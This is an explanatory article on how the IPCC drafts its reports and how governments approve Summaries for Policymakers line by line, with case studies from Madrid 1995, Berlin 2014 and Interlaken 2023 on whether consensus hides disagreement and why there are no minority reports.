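# IPCC line-by-line approval and whether consensus understates disagreement

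## How the IPCC writes a report and what governments sign

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses knowledge about climate change. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988. Every few years it publishes a series of long reports. Each main report has a short Summary for Policymakers (SPM), which government delegates approve sentence by sentence, working with the scientists who drafted it. The SPM is the part that ministers and journalists are most likely to read. It is published as a single agreed text, without a minority report in which dissenting members could set out their own findings and reasons.

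Some critics of this arrangement argue that seeking agreement hides how far experts differ and pushes estimates toward caution, while others complain that it shuts out sceptics. Defenders reply that the record shows no general bias. The dispute now also matters outside climate science, because international assessments of AI risk have copied some parts of the IPCC's procedure and rejected others. Much of the dispute depends on which texts governments negotiate, and they negotiate only a small fraction of what the IPCC publishes.

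### A panel of governments

The IPCC is a panel of countries. Under its procedures, as set out in IPCC (2013), any country that belongs to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization is a member, which includes nearly every country in the world. Government representatives make the decisions at the Panel's meetings and elect the Bureau, a few dozen scientists who manage the work through each cycle of reports. The current chair is Jim Skea, a British energy researcher. Researchers, mostly from universities and public institutes, volunteer their time to write the reports.

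The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors assess published research, often including their own. Three working groups divide the subject. Working Group I covers the physical science of how the climate is changing and why. Working Group II covers the impacts of that change, who is vulnerable, and how societies can adapt. Working Group III covers mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. A separate task force writes the methods that countries use to count their greenhouse gases. A full cycle produces a report from each working group, usually some special reports on narrower subjects, and a Synthesis Report that combines their findings. The sixth cycle ended with its Synthesis Report in March 2023, and the seventh is under way.

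### One report from outline to final session

The Working Group II report of the seventh cycle is a convenient one to follow, since it is about halfway through.

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The IPCC held the meeting for the whole seventh assessment in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024. The Bureau chooses the participants from people nominated by governments, observer organisations and Bureau members. The outline then goes to the Panel, where governments decide whether to produce the report and what it will cover before anyone writes a chapter. *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN environmental talks, records that delegates in Hangzhou reached consensus on the outlines of all three working group reports and opened the nomination of authors.

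The Bureau of the working group chooses the authors from lists submitted by governments and observer organisations, and can add other experts known for their publications. It has to aim for a range of scientific views, a geographical spread that includes developing countries, a balance of men and women, and a mix of people with and without previous IPCC experience. According to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, the selection for the seventh cycle took place in August 2025. The cycle's special report on cities, which is smaller than the main reports, has nearly 100 authors from more than 50 countries (IPCC, 2025). Coordinating lead authors run each chapter, lead authors write it, and they can recruit contributing authors for particular parts.

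Under the IPCC's procedures, lead authors should point out conflicting expert views when each has "significant scientific or technical support", and give the arguments on each side. A later clause repeats this for the final draft, with special emphasis on views relevant to the policy debate. This formally covers the SPM too, because the IPCC counts the SPM as part of the report. But the passages on preparing an SPM do not repeat the instruction, and a text of a few dozen pages has much less room for competing arguments than a chapter does.

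The first-order draft goes to outside experts for review, and governments receive a copy only for information. USAA-IPCC's *Engage*, a page from an alliance of American academic institutions, lists the dates of this review for Working Group II as 9 October to 4 December 2026, which is the normal eight weeks under the rules. After the authors revise, the second-order draft goes to experts and governments together for at least another eight weeks, and each government sends back a single integrated set of comments. The first review of the SPM happens at the same time. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who have no part in writing or reviewing it and who check that the authors deal properly with the comments. Drafts stay confidential until the end of the process, when the IPCC posts them on its website with the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can trace how a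 passage changed.

The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting the SPM, and governments get one more round of written comments on the final draft. Delegates and authors then carry out the line-by-line approval at the closing session, agreeing on every sentence, table and figure. The chapters behind the SPM, which make up the underlying report, go to the same session, but nobody negotiates their wording there.

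### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse an IPCC report by a decision at a session, not by signing it. The IPCC distinguishes three forms of endorsement, whose names are easy to confuse because they mean much the same thing in ordinary English.

*Approval* means that the text has gone through "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". *Adoption* means that governments endorse the text section by section, in practice about a page or less at a time. *Acceptance* means that governments consider the text "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter" but have not discussed it line by line. The IPCC adds in a fact sheet revised in January 2024 that acceptance involves no line-by-line consultation between scientists and governments.

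The phrase "working group" refers both to a team of scientists and to the meeting of governments that endorses the team's report. In the table below, it means the governments.

| Document | Endorsement | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| SPM of a working group report or special report | Approval | Working group; the Panel then accepts it and cannot change it |
| Underlying report (chapters and technical summary) | Acceptance | Working group |
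| SPM of the Synthesis Report | Approval | Panel |
| Longer text of the Synthesis Report | Adoption | Panel |
| Overview chapter of a greenhouse gas methodology report | Adoption | Panel |
| Remaining chapters of a greenhouse gas methodology report | Acceptance | Panel |
| Technical papers and supporting material | None | – |

Governments accept most of the pages the IPCC publishes without approving them line by line. The cover of an underlying report must carry the words "but not approved in detail". The claim that "governments agreed to every word" of an IPCC report is true of the SPM but false of the chapters, which remain the responsibility of their lead authors.

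The SPM and the chapters do constrain each other, though. Approval of an SPM signifies that it is consistent with the facts in the chapters, and the session should consult the coordinating lead authors to make sure of this. Once delegates have settled the wording, the lead authors edit any chapter that no longer matches it. Apart from grammar and minor editing, the rules allow no other changes to a chapter after acceptance. Whether this lets governments influence the science depends on how big the edits are, which one can check because the authors have to identify each edit in writing.

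### Calibrated language

IPCC authors describe uncertainty with a fixed vocabulary, including terms like "likely" and "high confidence", which the IPCC calls calibrated language. It is meant to ensure that a term means the same thing in a chapter on glaciers as in one on crop yields. In the fourth assessment, published in 2007, each working group could choose among several approaches. A 2010 guidance note gave all three groups the same framework, which the IPCC kept unchanged for the sixth assessment.

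Chapter authors first rate the *evidence* for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the *agreement* as low, medium or high. Under the IPCC's procedures, this second rating describes how far published findings agree with each other, not whether the chapter team agreed or whether governments objected to a sentence.

The team uses those two ratings to assign a level of *confidence*: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence is highest when evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when evidence is limited and agreement is low. No formula covers the cases in between, so two teams with the same pair of ratings may reasonably choose different levels. Confidence is different from probability, so a team could have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

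Where the authors can put a number on the uncertainty, they add a term for *likelihood*, and these terms do stand for probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
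| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The upper likelihood categories overlap by design. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, so a reader can't tell from the word alone whether the estimate was 70% or 88%. A likelihood term given without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence.

The 2021 SPM of Working Group I uses both the likelihood and confidence scales in its estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. It gives the "very likely range" as "between 2°C (high confidence) and 5°C (medium confidence)". "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90% that the true figure lies within the range. The confidence levels are separate judgements about each end, so a reader who remembers only "2 to 5 degrees" misses that the upper limit is held with less confidence than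 the lower one. The same paragraph gives a best estimate of 3°C and a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least two in three.

This sentence gives much more information than most expert committees offer. It includes the upper tail, the high and improbable end of the range where the damage is often greatest. It doesn't show how individual authors differed, because they assign the ratings jointly. If one author would have put the ceiling at 4.5°C and another at 6°C, the disagreement could appear only as a wider range or a lower level of confidence.

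### The seventh cycle in December 2026

Drafting of the three main reports is well advanced, but governments have not agreed when to publish them. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa, they have failed six times in a row to settle the timeline. In Lima in October 2025, the Panel agreed on a work plan for 2026 only (IPCC, 2025).

The second global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports out in time to inform it. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among those resisting this timeline. They argue that a compressed schedule would harm scientific rigour and make it harder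 for developing countries to take part. Island states see the resistance as delay for its own sake, and one Pacific climate envoy called it a "travesty".

Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four schedules, which Bomzan sets out. All four put the Working Group I report in April or May 2028. The Working Group II report would follow between July 2028 and April 2029, and the Working Group III report between September 2028 and July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake closes in June 2028, so only the Working Group I report, on the physical science, would be ready before then. The remaining dispute is over whether the other two reports will be ready in time for the summit itself.

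The deadlock nearly stopped the work, because some countries objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour one timeline. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent the money it had. The Panel resumed its session online in early December and agreed on a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries had been able to take part. Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's press release about the result was "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

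The Panel again postponed its decision on the timeline, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had warned in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The March meeting falls after that deadline, so the earlier schedules are already at risk.

The Panel is also discussing its principles and procedures, which it should review every five years. The IPCC (2026) reported that delegates took this up in Bangkok in March, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin observed that friction over the timeline affected that debate too. The expert review of the first Working Group III draft runs until 2 February 2027, and the special report on cities is due for approval and publication in March 2027. Its SPM will be the first of the cycle that governments go through line by line.

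## What line-by-line approval changes

Line-by-line approval is the last chance to change a summary and the only stage at which governments and authors settle the wording face to face. An in-person session on a working group report takes about five days and often overruns. Delegates come with positions prepared from earlier drafts. They may receive the authors' final version only a day or even an hour before the session opens, according to *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024), a chapter based on interviews with participants and observation of sessions.

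### How a sentence gets through

Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a podium where a working group co-chair sits with the people who wrote the section under discussion. Staff show the text on a screen, with the current passage highlighted in yellow. The authors explain what they have changed since the last draft and which part of the chapters supports the passage. Delegates who want to speak raise their country's flag, and the co-chair presses them for concrete wording instead of general complaints. The authors then judge whether each proposal accurately reflects the chapter. When nobody else asks to speak, the co-chair treats the silence as agreement and moves on.

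If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair sends them to a *huddle*, an informal talk with the authors at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a *contact group*, which meets in its own room. A richer and a poorer country each supply one of its two chairs. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* shows this process in a flowchart based partly on observations of IPCC plenaries from 2014 to 2022. A group may need a few minutes or several days. Some delegates send a photo of the proposed wording to their capital or phone a minister. The result then goes back to the full session, where any delegation can reopen it.

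When even this fails, governments can record the disagreement in the summary, usually in a footnote, or in the minutes of the session. Delegates prefer the minutes because they don't like to see their country named in the summary. Governments can also agree to delete the passage.

The authors can refuse wording that the chapters don't support, and changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. They also control the confidence ratings. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" rating in Interlaken in 2023 and India asked to delete the sentence, IPCC chair Hoesung Lee reminded delegates that the authors were responsible for the ratings.

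A government that can't get its own wording approved can still block the authors' wording. Authors can veto changes that are inconsistent with the chapters, but a deletion is almost always consistent, because removing a true statement rarely makes the remaining ones false. So authors can keep errors out of a summary more easily than they can keep findings in. They can argue for a finding that governments want to delete, and occasionally they threaten to leave. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. According to De Pryck, delegates became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

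Few governments take much part in line-by-line approval. About 100 attend a typical session, and Hughes counts roughly 30 as core participants. In published records of the three working group sessions of the sixth assessment, the EU and its member countries made 24% of the interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Most countries send a single delegate, who can't be in the main hall and in a contact group at the same time.

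### How much of the text changes

Most accounts of approval sessions are anecdotes from people who attended. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, measured the changes instead. For the eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014, they compared the draft that governments received for written comment with the final text. All eight had grown, by between 17% and 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518, excluding figures and tables.

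Not all of this growth happens in the session, because the authors first revise the draft in response to the written comments. To separate the two stages, the team catalogued every revision to one summary, on climate impacts, which governments approved in 2014. They found 886 revisions. The authors had made 598 of them before the session, and the other 288 came during it. The team then assigned up to two purposes to each revision:

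| Purpose of revision | Share before the session | Share during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

The approval session produced about a third of the revisions but nearly half of the growth in length. Governments seem mostly to ask for additions, such as another example, another affected group, or a sentence on what a finding implies.

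Heavy deletion is much rarer. Six of the eight summaries lost between 7 and 17 words for every 100 they gained. The exceptions were the 2007 impacts summary, which lost 47, and the 2014 mitigation summary, which lost 33. Both went through unusually tense sessions.

These numbers have limits. Three of the four researchers had helped to produce the impacts summary whose revisions they classified, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group. They knew better than an outsider why each change was made, but they were judging their own work. The team did not classify the revisions in the two summaries with the heaviest deletions, where political pressure would be easiest to see. The categories can also hide a motive. An extra example that a delegate requests because it will help in treaty talks still counts as comprehensiveness.

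A passage can grow even when some governments oppose it. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed text on the *carbon budget*, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. According to *Changing climate change*, it was among the most controversial topics of the session and the last part of the summary to be approved. The IPCC authors had expected opposition and made sure that the chapter supported them. Mach and colleagues counted 145 words of findings on cumulative emissions in the review draft and 275 in the final text. A longer summary isn't always better, either. The 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make its message harder to pass on.

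Word counts can't show what a change does to the meaning of a text. For that it helps to separate four effects:

- Clarification makes a statement easier to understand or more exact without altering the claim. In Berlin in 2014, delegates accepted a Swiss proposal that the report "assesses literature" instead of "focuses on literature".
- Dilution weakens a claim, through a lower level of certainty, a vaguer term or an added condition. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed dropping "very" from the finding that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. The published summary kept the word.
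- Omission leaves out something that the chapters support. The 2014 synthesis summary lost an entire box of 156 words about the objective of the UN climate treaty, which is to prevent dangerous interference with the climate.
- Added emphasis gives more prominence to a point that nobody disputes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records that Saudi Arabia and China wanted the mitigation summary to spell out that it recommends no particular goals. Switzerland called this superfluous, but delegates agreed to add that the report recommends no particular option.

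Which effect dominates depends a great deal on the subject, as three sessions show.

### Madrid 1995: detecting human influence

At the Madrid session on the physical science report of the second assessment, governments had to agree on what to say about whether scientists could yet detect a human effect on the climate. They approved a sentence that became famous: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." The wording is cautious. "Discernible" means only that scientists could detect the influence, whatever its size, and "the balance of evidence" implies that the evidence was not conclusive.

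Saudi Arabia was the most persistent objector. Mohammad Al-Sabban, who led its delegation and was also its chief negotiator in the UN climate talks, repeatedly challenged the text. Hughes recounts that notes passed between the Saudi delegation and Don Pearlman, an industry lobbyist. The Saudis also stayed away from the smaller group in which other delegates and the authors worked out acceptable language, then objected to that language in the full session.

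Ben Santer, the lead author who had to defend the text, lost his temper and said the Saudis could have raised their concerns in the group. Al-Sabban replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced a footnote naming it as the only country that disagreed.

The objections took up a lot of the session's time, but the finding of human influence survived. The dispute was about how certain a physical finding was, and the authors could answer it from their chapter, but the motive looks more political. Hughes traces Saudi interventions back to 1990 and finds that they repeatedly concerned the confidence attached to findings and any wording that singled out carbon dioxide. By the sixth assessment, the Saudi delegation had largely moved on to wording about phasing out fossil fuels. That shift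 is better explained by concern about the consequences of the findings than by doubt about the physics.

### Berlin 2014: grouping countries by income

In Berlin, governments reviewed the mitigation summary of the fifth assessment, about 20 months before they concluded the Paris Agreement. Figures in the draft grouped countries by income and by region to show where emissions had grown.

This was highly contentious because the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets only for a fixed list of developed countries. Many developed countries wanted the next agreement to move away from that list, and a chart of fast-rising emissions in middle-income countries would help their case. Several developing countries with growing economies and emissions wanted to keep the distinction, and a chart of emissions since 1850 would help theirs. The authors knew this from the written comments. China had complained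 that the draft highlighted emissions between 2000 and 2010 and neglected both the longer record and emissions per person. Other reviewers complained that the draft played down developing countries' growing share of emissions.

In the contact group, Malaysia and the Philippines led the criticism of the method, according to *Third World Resurgence*, a magazine from the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia. The authors had kept each country in the same income group from 1970 to 2010. Saudi Arabia argued that this could distort the results because some countries had moved between groups during those years.

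The criticism is partly valid. If a country was poor in 1970 and fairly rich by 2010, the charts would still put four decades of its emissions into a single income group. But if countries can switch groups, a group's total jumps whenever a large country joins it. Researchers routinely face such choices and usually explain their method in a caption.

In Berlin, the contact group met over three days without reaching agreement, and governments deleted the figures and the accompanying paragraphs. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while Mach and colleagues count three figures and 10 panels. A section on international cooperation also shrank from 677 words to 233.

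The method was probably not the main issue. Opponents of the income groups said they were worried policymakers would use the summary in the treaty talks. The deleted panels also included some that grouped countries by region, even though the Saudi statement quoted by the Third World Network had offered geographic region as a sound basis for comparison.

Thirteen countries recorded reservations about the income groups in the official minutes (IPCC, 2014). They included Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but also India, Malaysia, Bolivia and the Maldives, so the opposition extended beyond oil exporters. In Madrid, an objection from one country could be worn down, but with this many countries opposed and a deadline approaching, deletion was the only way to finish.

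Governments disagreed about what the figures for each country's emissions would mean for them, but the experts did not dispute the figures themselves. The Berlin summary therefore shows governments removing information that scientists were ready to give, and is a poor example of consensus hiding a dispute among scientists.

### Interlaken 2023: choosing what to repeat

The synthesis report of the sixth assessment combined reports that governments had already approved, and its draft summary often copied their text word for word. Delegates therefore had little new science to dispute, so they argued about what to include. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) records those arguments almost sentence by sentence.

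France, with support from 15 other countries, asked to add a figure tracing the path from emissions to warming. Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it, and India also suggested a figure on historical and regional emissions. A small group of delegates met but failed to agree, and the summary included neither figure. The record contains no scientific objection to the French proposal. Jim Skea, then a co-chair of the mitigation group, said many authors shared its supporters' disappointment. France's figure had not been in the draft summary, so comparing the draft with the final text would not reveal its omission.

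Denmark, Norway and Germany asked for a sentence stating that electricity from solar and wind was now cheaper than fossil energy in many regions. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed it. The authors offered a substitute, that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones. India and Brazil thought that even this favoured developed countries. Governments approved the substitute, which is a clear case of dilution because it leaves out solar, wind and fossil fuels and turns a definite statement about cost into a possibility.

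Another change is harder to classify. The draft warned that carbon dioxide from existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure would exceed the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. At Saudi Arabia's request, the session added "without additional abatement". Abatement means reducing a plant's emissions while it keeps running, for example by capturing the carbon dioxide. The phrase makes the sentence more exact, since the estimate depends on that condition. It also draws attention to fitting equipment to power plants instead of closing them. Germany said the phrase seemed to prescribe policy, but the authors considered the text balanced.

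India, with Saudi Arabia, China, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico, also won added emphasis on past emissions. The draft focused on the carbon dioxide released between 1990 and 2019, which is 42% of the total since 1850. New Zealand, the United States and Australia liked that focus because it showed how emissions had accelerated. India's group wanted the summary to mention the other 58%, released from 1850 to 1989, because developed countries were responsible for much of it. The authors confirmed that both figures were accurate, and the summary includes both.

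Some objections did not change the text. India asked to delete a sentence stating that carbon dioxide concentrations in 2019 were higher than at any time in at least two million years. Nineteen countries spoke against the deletion, and the sentence stayed unchanged.

Delegates also bargained across topics. When Germany and France wanted more on the obstacles to removing carbon dioxide from the air, the Saudi delegate warned that she would then need similar language on solar and other renewables elsewhere in the report. The authors had to consider whether including a true and useful sentence in one place would mean losing another one later.

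The session finished two days late. Many delegates from developing countries couldn't change their flights and had left by Saturday night, and India called the process "compromised". Lee answered that the Panel had "never finished an approval" on schedule. By Sunday, with few people left in the room, even the United States and Saudi Arabia were urging the meeting to accept the authors' text on one of the headline statements. Exhaustion can evidently help the authors as well as hurt them, but when a session overruns, the countries that can afford to stay make the final decisions.

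### Were the changes political?

John Houghton, who had co-chaired the IPCC's physical science group, wrote in 2007 that "no changes were made" to the summaries "for political or ideological reasons". De Pryck quotes this as typical of how the IPCC used to describe approval, and notes that social scientists have increasingly challenged that description.

Houghton's claim holds up best as a claim about accuracy. None of the three sessions produced a sentence that the authors rejected as contrary to their chapters. The claim may also fit the physical science summaries, which Houghton knew best, more closely than the others. It fails as a claim about motives, because delegates in Berlin gave the coming treaty as a reason for their objections. Robert Stavins, an American economist who had drafted the section on international cooperation, reported that delegates were open about this in closed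 meetings. In an account that Hughes quotes, Stavins wrote that they "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". When some newspapers took this as an attack on the IPCC as a whole, Stavins objected in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that he had criticized only one section of one summary.

Researchers who have watched these sessions don't claim that governments rewrite the science. Hughes finds that most interventions swap words or reorder sentences, sometimes for the better. De Pryck thinks that most government comments make a summary clearer, and that some give authors a useful "reality check" on abstract statements. Both see problems in passages that bear on the UN climate talks, such as those about who caused climate change or how to group countries. On these passages, the session starts to work like a treaty negotiation.

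Political influence may also enter before the approval session, when governments comment on drafts. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied governments' written comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. Authors were more likely to accept a comment when it came from the country where one of the section's authors worked. The pattern held for both additions and deletions, and it included substantive changes. Crippa and Bayer don't think that governments pressured authors, because authors who were themselves government employees showed no favouritism. They suggest that academics have career reasons to keep their home government happy. The main finding is a correlation, however, and the favouritism did not appear in a survey experiment that asked IPCC authors to judge comments from randomly chosen countries. Crippa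 and Bayer attribute this to the artificial setting, in which authors decided alone and could not appeal to the chapters. The experiment's result could also mean that governments write better comments on subjects where their own researchers are strong.

Authors can also give way before anyone asks. They check the written comments for red lines, and De Pryck notes that this may lead them to censor themselves. A passage they drop while drafting never appears on the screen, and no record of the session shows that it is missing.

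### What governments get, and what they can't touch

The main defence of approval is that it commits governments to the result. Rajendra Pachauri, then IPCC chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the report because they had approved it. A government that has argued over every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it later as the work of activists. Field told Inside Climate News, for *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, that the process was "a little jewel". Field sees it as the one place where scientists can test their explanations on governments and governments can help shape messages that work for them.

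Approval commits governments to the findings, but only fairly weakly. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the special report on 1.5°C of warming, then stated in the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate summit in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. These countries had not rejected the findings during the approval session, when they would have had to argue with the authors. But the United States would have had little reason to add a disclaimer if approval meant nothing. Campaign groups also value approval, and now use approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits.

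The other defence is that deleted material stays in the chapters. Governments in Berlin could take the income groups out of the summary but not out of the full report, and several authors published the deleted figures in *Science* within months, so a researcher could find the material easily. But Hughes found that authors expect few people apart from reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter. The Berlin deletions also included the summary's references to the relevant chapters, so a minister's adviser who read only the summary would not have known there was anything to look for.

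## What consensus means at the IPCC and why it has no minority reports

The IPCC approves a text by consensus when nobody in the room still objects strongly enough to stop it, which is a weaker condition than everyone agreeing. The Berlin summary of 2014 is a consensus document in this sense, even though 13 governments put reservations in the minutes.

### Consensus, belief and majorities

A group reaches *procedural consensus* when no participant maintains an objection, though some may still think the text is wrong. *Agreement of belief* exists when experts, asked separately, give much the same answer. A *majority opinion* is what more than half of a group thinks, however strongly the rest disagree.

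In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC, the geographer Hulme reports a similar distinction from the sociologist Steve Fuller, who calls consensus "essential" when a group reaches it by deliberating and "accidental" when people arrive at the same view on their own. If twenty glaciologists separately reach the same estimate, their agreement is evidence about glaciers, at least if they didn't all use the same model. If they reach it together in a meeting, some of the agreement may be due to the meeting.

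Hulme also cites three conditions from the philosopher Boaz Miller for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge. The experts should share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence should seem to converge, and the group should be socially diverse. These conditions are hard for the IPCC to meet. Its authors range from physicists to economists, who don't always accept the same kinds of evidence, and choosing authors by nationality can conflict with choosing them by expertise.

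At the Panel's session in Bangkok in March 2026, countries failed to reach consensus even though a majority appeared to agree. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, said that a majority of countries wanted the three main reports in time for the global stocktake in 2028. There was no vote to confirm this, and Hare openly criticized the countries that wanted more time, but the published record of who supported whom supports his claim. Thirteen countries backed the Cook Islands when it defended the faster schedule, and five backed Saudi Arabia's slower one. The Panel did not decide on a schedule because the minority maintained its objection.

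Delegates at the same session also reached consensus on a text about the review of the IPCC's own rules without agreeing on what it meant. The text noted the "diversity of views" and left the matter to future sessions "as appropriate". Some countries concluded that the review was over, and others that it had only just begun. Skea told Carbon Brief that the session's consensus decisions did more to postpone decisions than to make them.

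### Authors first, then governments

The IPCC seeks consensus twice. Chapter authors try to agree on what the published evidence supports, and government delegates later try to agree on sentences they can all accept. Either group can reach agreement even if the other does not.

The "agreement" rating in the IPCC's calibrated language measures neither of these. Delegates discussed what the word meant in 2007, when they met to approve the fourth assessment's mitigation report. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *9th Session of IPCC Working Group III and 26th Session of IPCC* (2007), China and the United States were among those who wanted the summary to make clear that it referred to published literature, not experts. Delegates settled on "concurrence in the literature". They preferred "convergence", but it was also part of the name of a well-known proposal for sharing out emissions.

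In Berlin, the authors agreed but the governments did not. In 1990, by contrast, the first assessment gave governments a report they could use, but some experts did not share its conclusions. John Houghton, who co-chaired the physical science group, wrote in the foreword that there was "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate". He still called the report an authoritative statement of the views of the international scientific community, because peer review had helped to ensure "a high degree of consensus".

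In a smaller case from 2007, governments decided how visible a dispute among experts should be. Economists disagreed about how to compare national incomes in long-term emissions scenarios. Some used market exchange rates, while others used purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Kenya reminded the session that critics had accused the IPCC of using the wrong method in its previous assessment. Switzerland and Sweden proposed deleting the reference to the debate, arguing that it would not interest policymakers, but the UK and Uganda objected. Delegates moved the reference to a footnote. The summary also noted that the choice of method made little difference to projected emissions, which is a fairly good reason for not giving the dispute more space.

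### What the rules allow when consensus fails

Paragraph 10 of the *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, the IPCC's basic rulebook, requires the Panel and its working groups to use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus (IPCC, 2013). If the body concerned judges that consensus is impossible, the next step depends on what it is deciding.

For procedural questions, the Panel follows the General Regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which provide for votes. The dispute over the timeline is arguably procedural, so the Panel might be able to settle it by vote, but it has kept looking for consensus.

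When a report is up for approval, adoption or acceptance, paragraph 10 requires that "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". It does not mention a vote in these cases. Differing views on scientific, technical or socio-economic matters belong in the document itself, "as appropriate in the context", while those on policy or procedure belong in the report of the session, the IPCC's name for its minutes.

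A single government therefore has no formal veto over a summary. A working group can approve a sentence over an objection, provided that it explains the differing view and records it if asked. In practice an objector has more power than that, because delegates and chairs try hard to avoid using the clause. The clause also doesn't define when consensus has become impossible, how long a recorded view can be, or who decides whether an objection is about science or policy. A government that dislikes a finding for political reasons has an incentive to call its objection scientific, because the objection could then appear in the summary and not just in the minutes.

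A working group's summary then goes to the full Panel. Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013), the Panel must note "any substantial disagreements" before accepting the summary. For technical papers, which governments review but do not approve, the Bureau can add a footnote with differing views from the last government review if the paper doesn't otherwise reflect them adequately.

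Paragraph 10 covers decisions by bodies in which governments sit, so it is of little use to a dissenting scientist. Other rules protect scientific dissent. The lecture slides *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025) cite an instruction that lead authors must record views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view" but are scientifically or technically valid. But the lead authors decide what is valid. If colleagues reject an author's argument, this instruction does not entitle the author to publish it in the report under their own name.

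The IPCC publishes no minority reports, but its rules don't explicitly ban them. Paragraph 10 gives a government the right to have a differing view recorded, but doesn't provide for a separate text with its own findings, evidence and reasons. Hulme writes that IPCC procedures allow formal "minority reports" on summaries and that governments rarely use the option, but this slightly overstates what the rules provide.

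### How governments have used the clause

The clearest uses are two footnotes in the 2007 mitigation summary, one of them about nuclear power. Delegates had argued over whether nuclear energy could make an "increased" or only a "moderately increased" contribution to cutting emissions, before the drafters switched to numbers. The new sentence stated that nuclear power supplied 16% of electricity in 2005 and could supply 18% in 2030, at carbon prices of up to 50 dollars a tonne, with safety, weapons proliferation and waste as constraints. Austria objected that this ignored a decline in nuclear power between 2002 and 2006. The working group approved the sentence anyway, with the footnote "Austria could not agree with this statement."

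That footnote names the dissenter but gives no reason. World Nuclear News' *IPCC sees role for nuclear energy* reported a further Austrian concern that the summary also leaves out. Total electricity use was expected to grow a lot, so even a slightly larger nuclear share would mean far more nuclear generation.

The other footnote is more informative. Tuvalu disputed a statement that forest projects could reduce emissions considerably "at low cost", and wanted the text to refer to "initial" low costs. Bert Metz, one of the co-chairs, replied that the chapter gave no basis for "initial". Tuvalu's footnote cites a page of the report which states that the cost of forest projects rises significantly when it includes what the land could have earned in other uses. The footnote comes close to what a good minority report would do, because it identifies the claim, the evidence against it and who objects,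 all in a single sentence.

In 2018, Saudi Arabia attached a longer statement to its acceptance of the special report on 1.5°C of warming. It objected to passages about *nationally determined contributions*, the climate pledges that countries make under the Paris Agreement. The Saudi delegation argued that the Panel had agreed when planning the report to leave these out, and annexed a list of sections it wanted removed. In the extracts that Skea quotes, the delegation complains about the report's mandate, not about whether the passages were true.

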